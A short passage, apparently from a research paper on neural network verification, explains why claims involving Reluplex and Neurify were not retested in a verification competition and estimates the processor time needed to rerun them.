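The claims that the competition did not retest all involve Reluplex or Neurify, neither of which entered these editions. Marabou and α,β-CROWN differ too much from Reluplex and Neurify to substitute for them. Checking these claims would require rerunning the original programs. At up to two hours per query, running Reluplex on all 186 queries on a single core would take at most 15.5 days of processor time.
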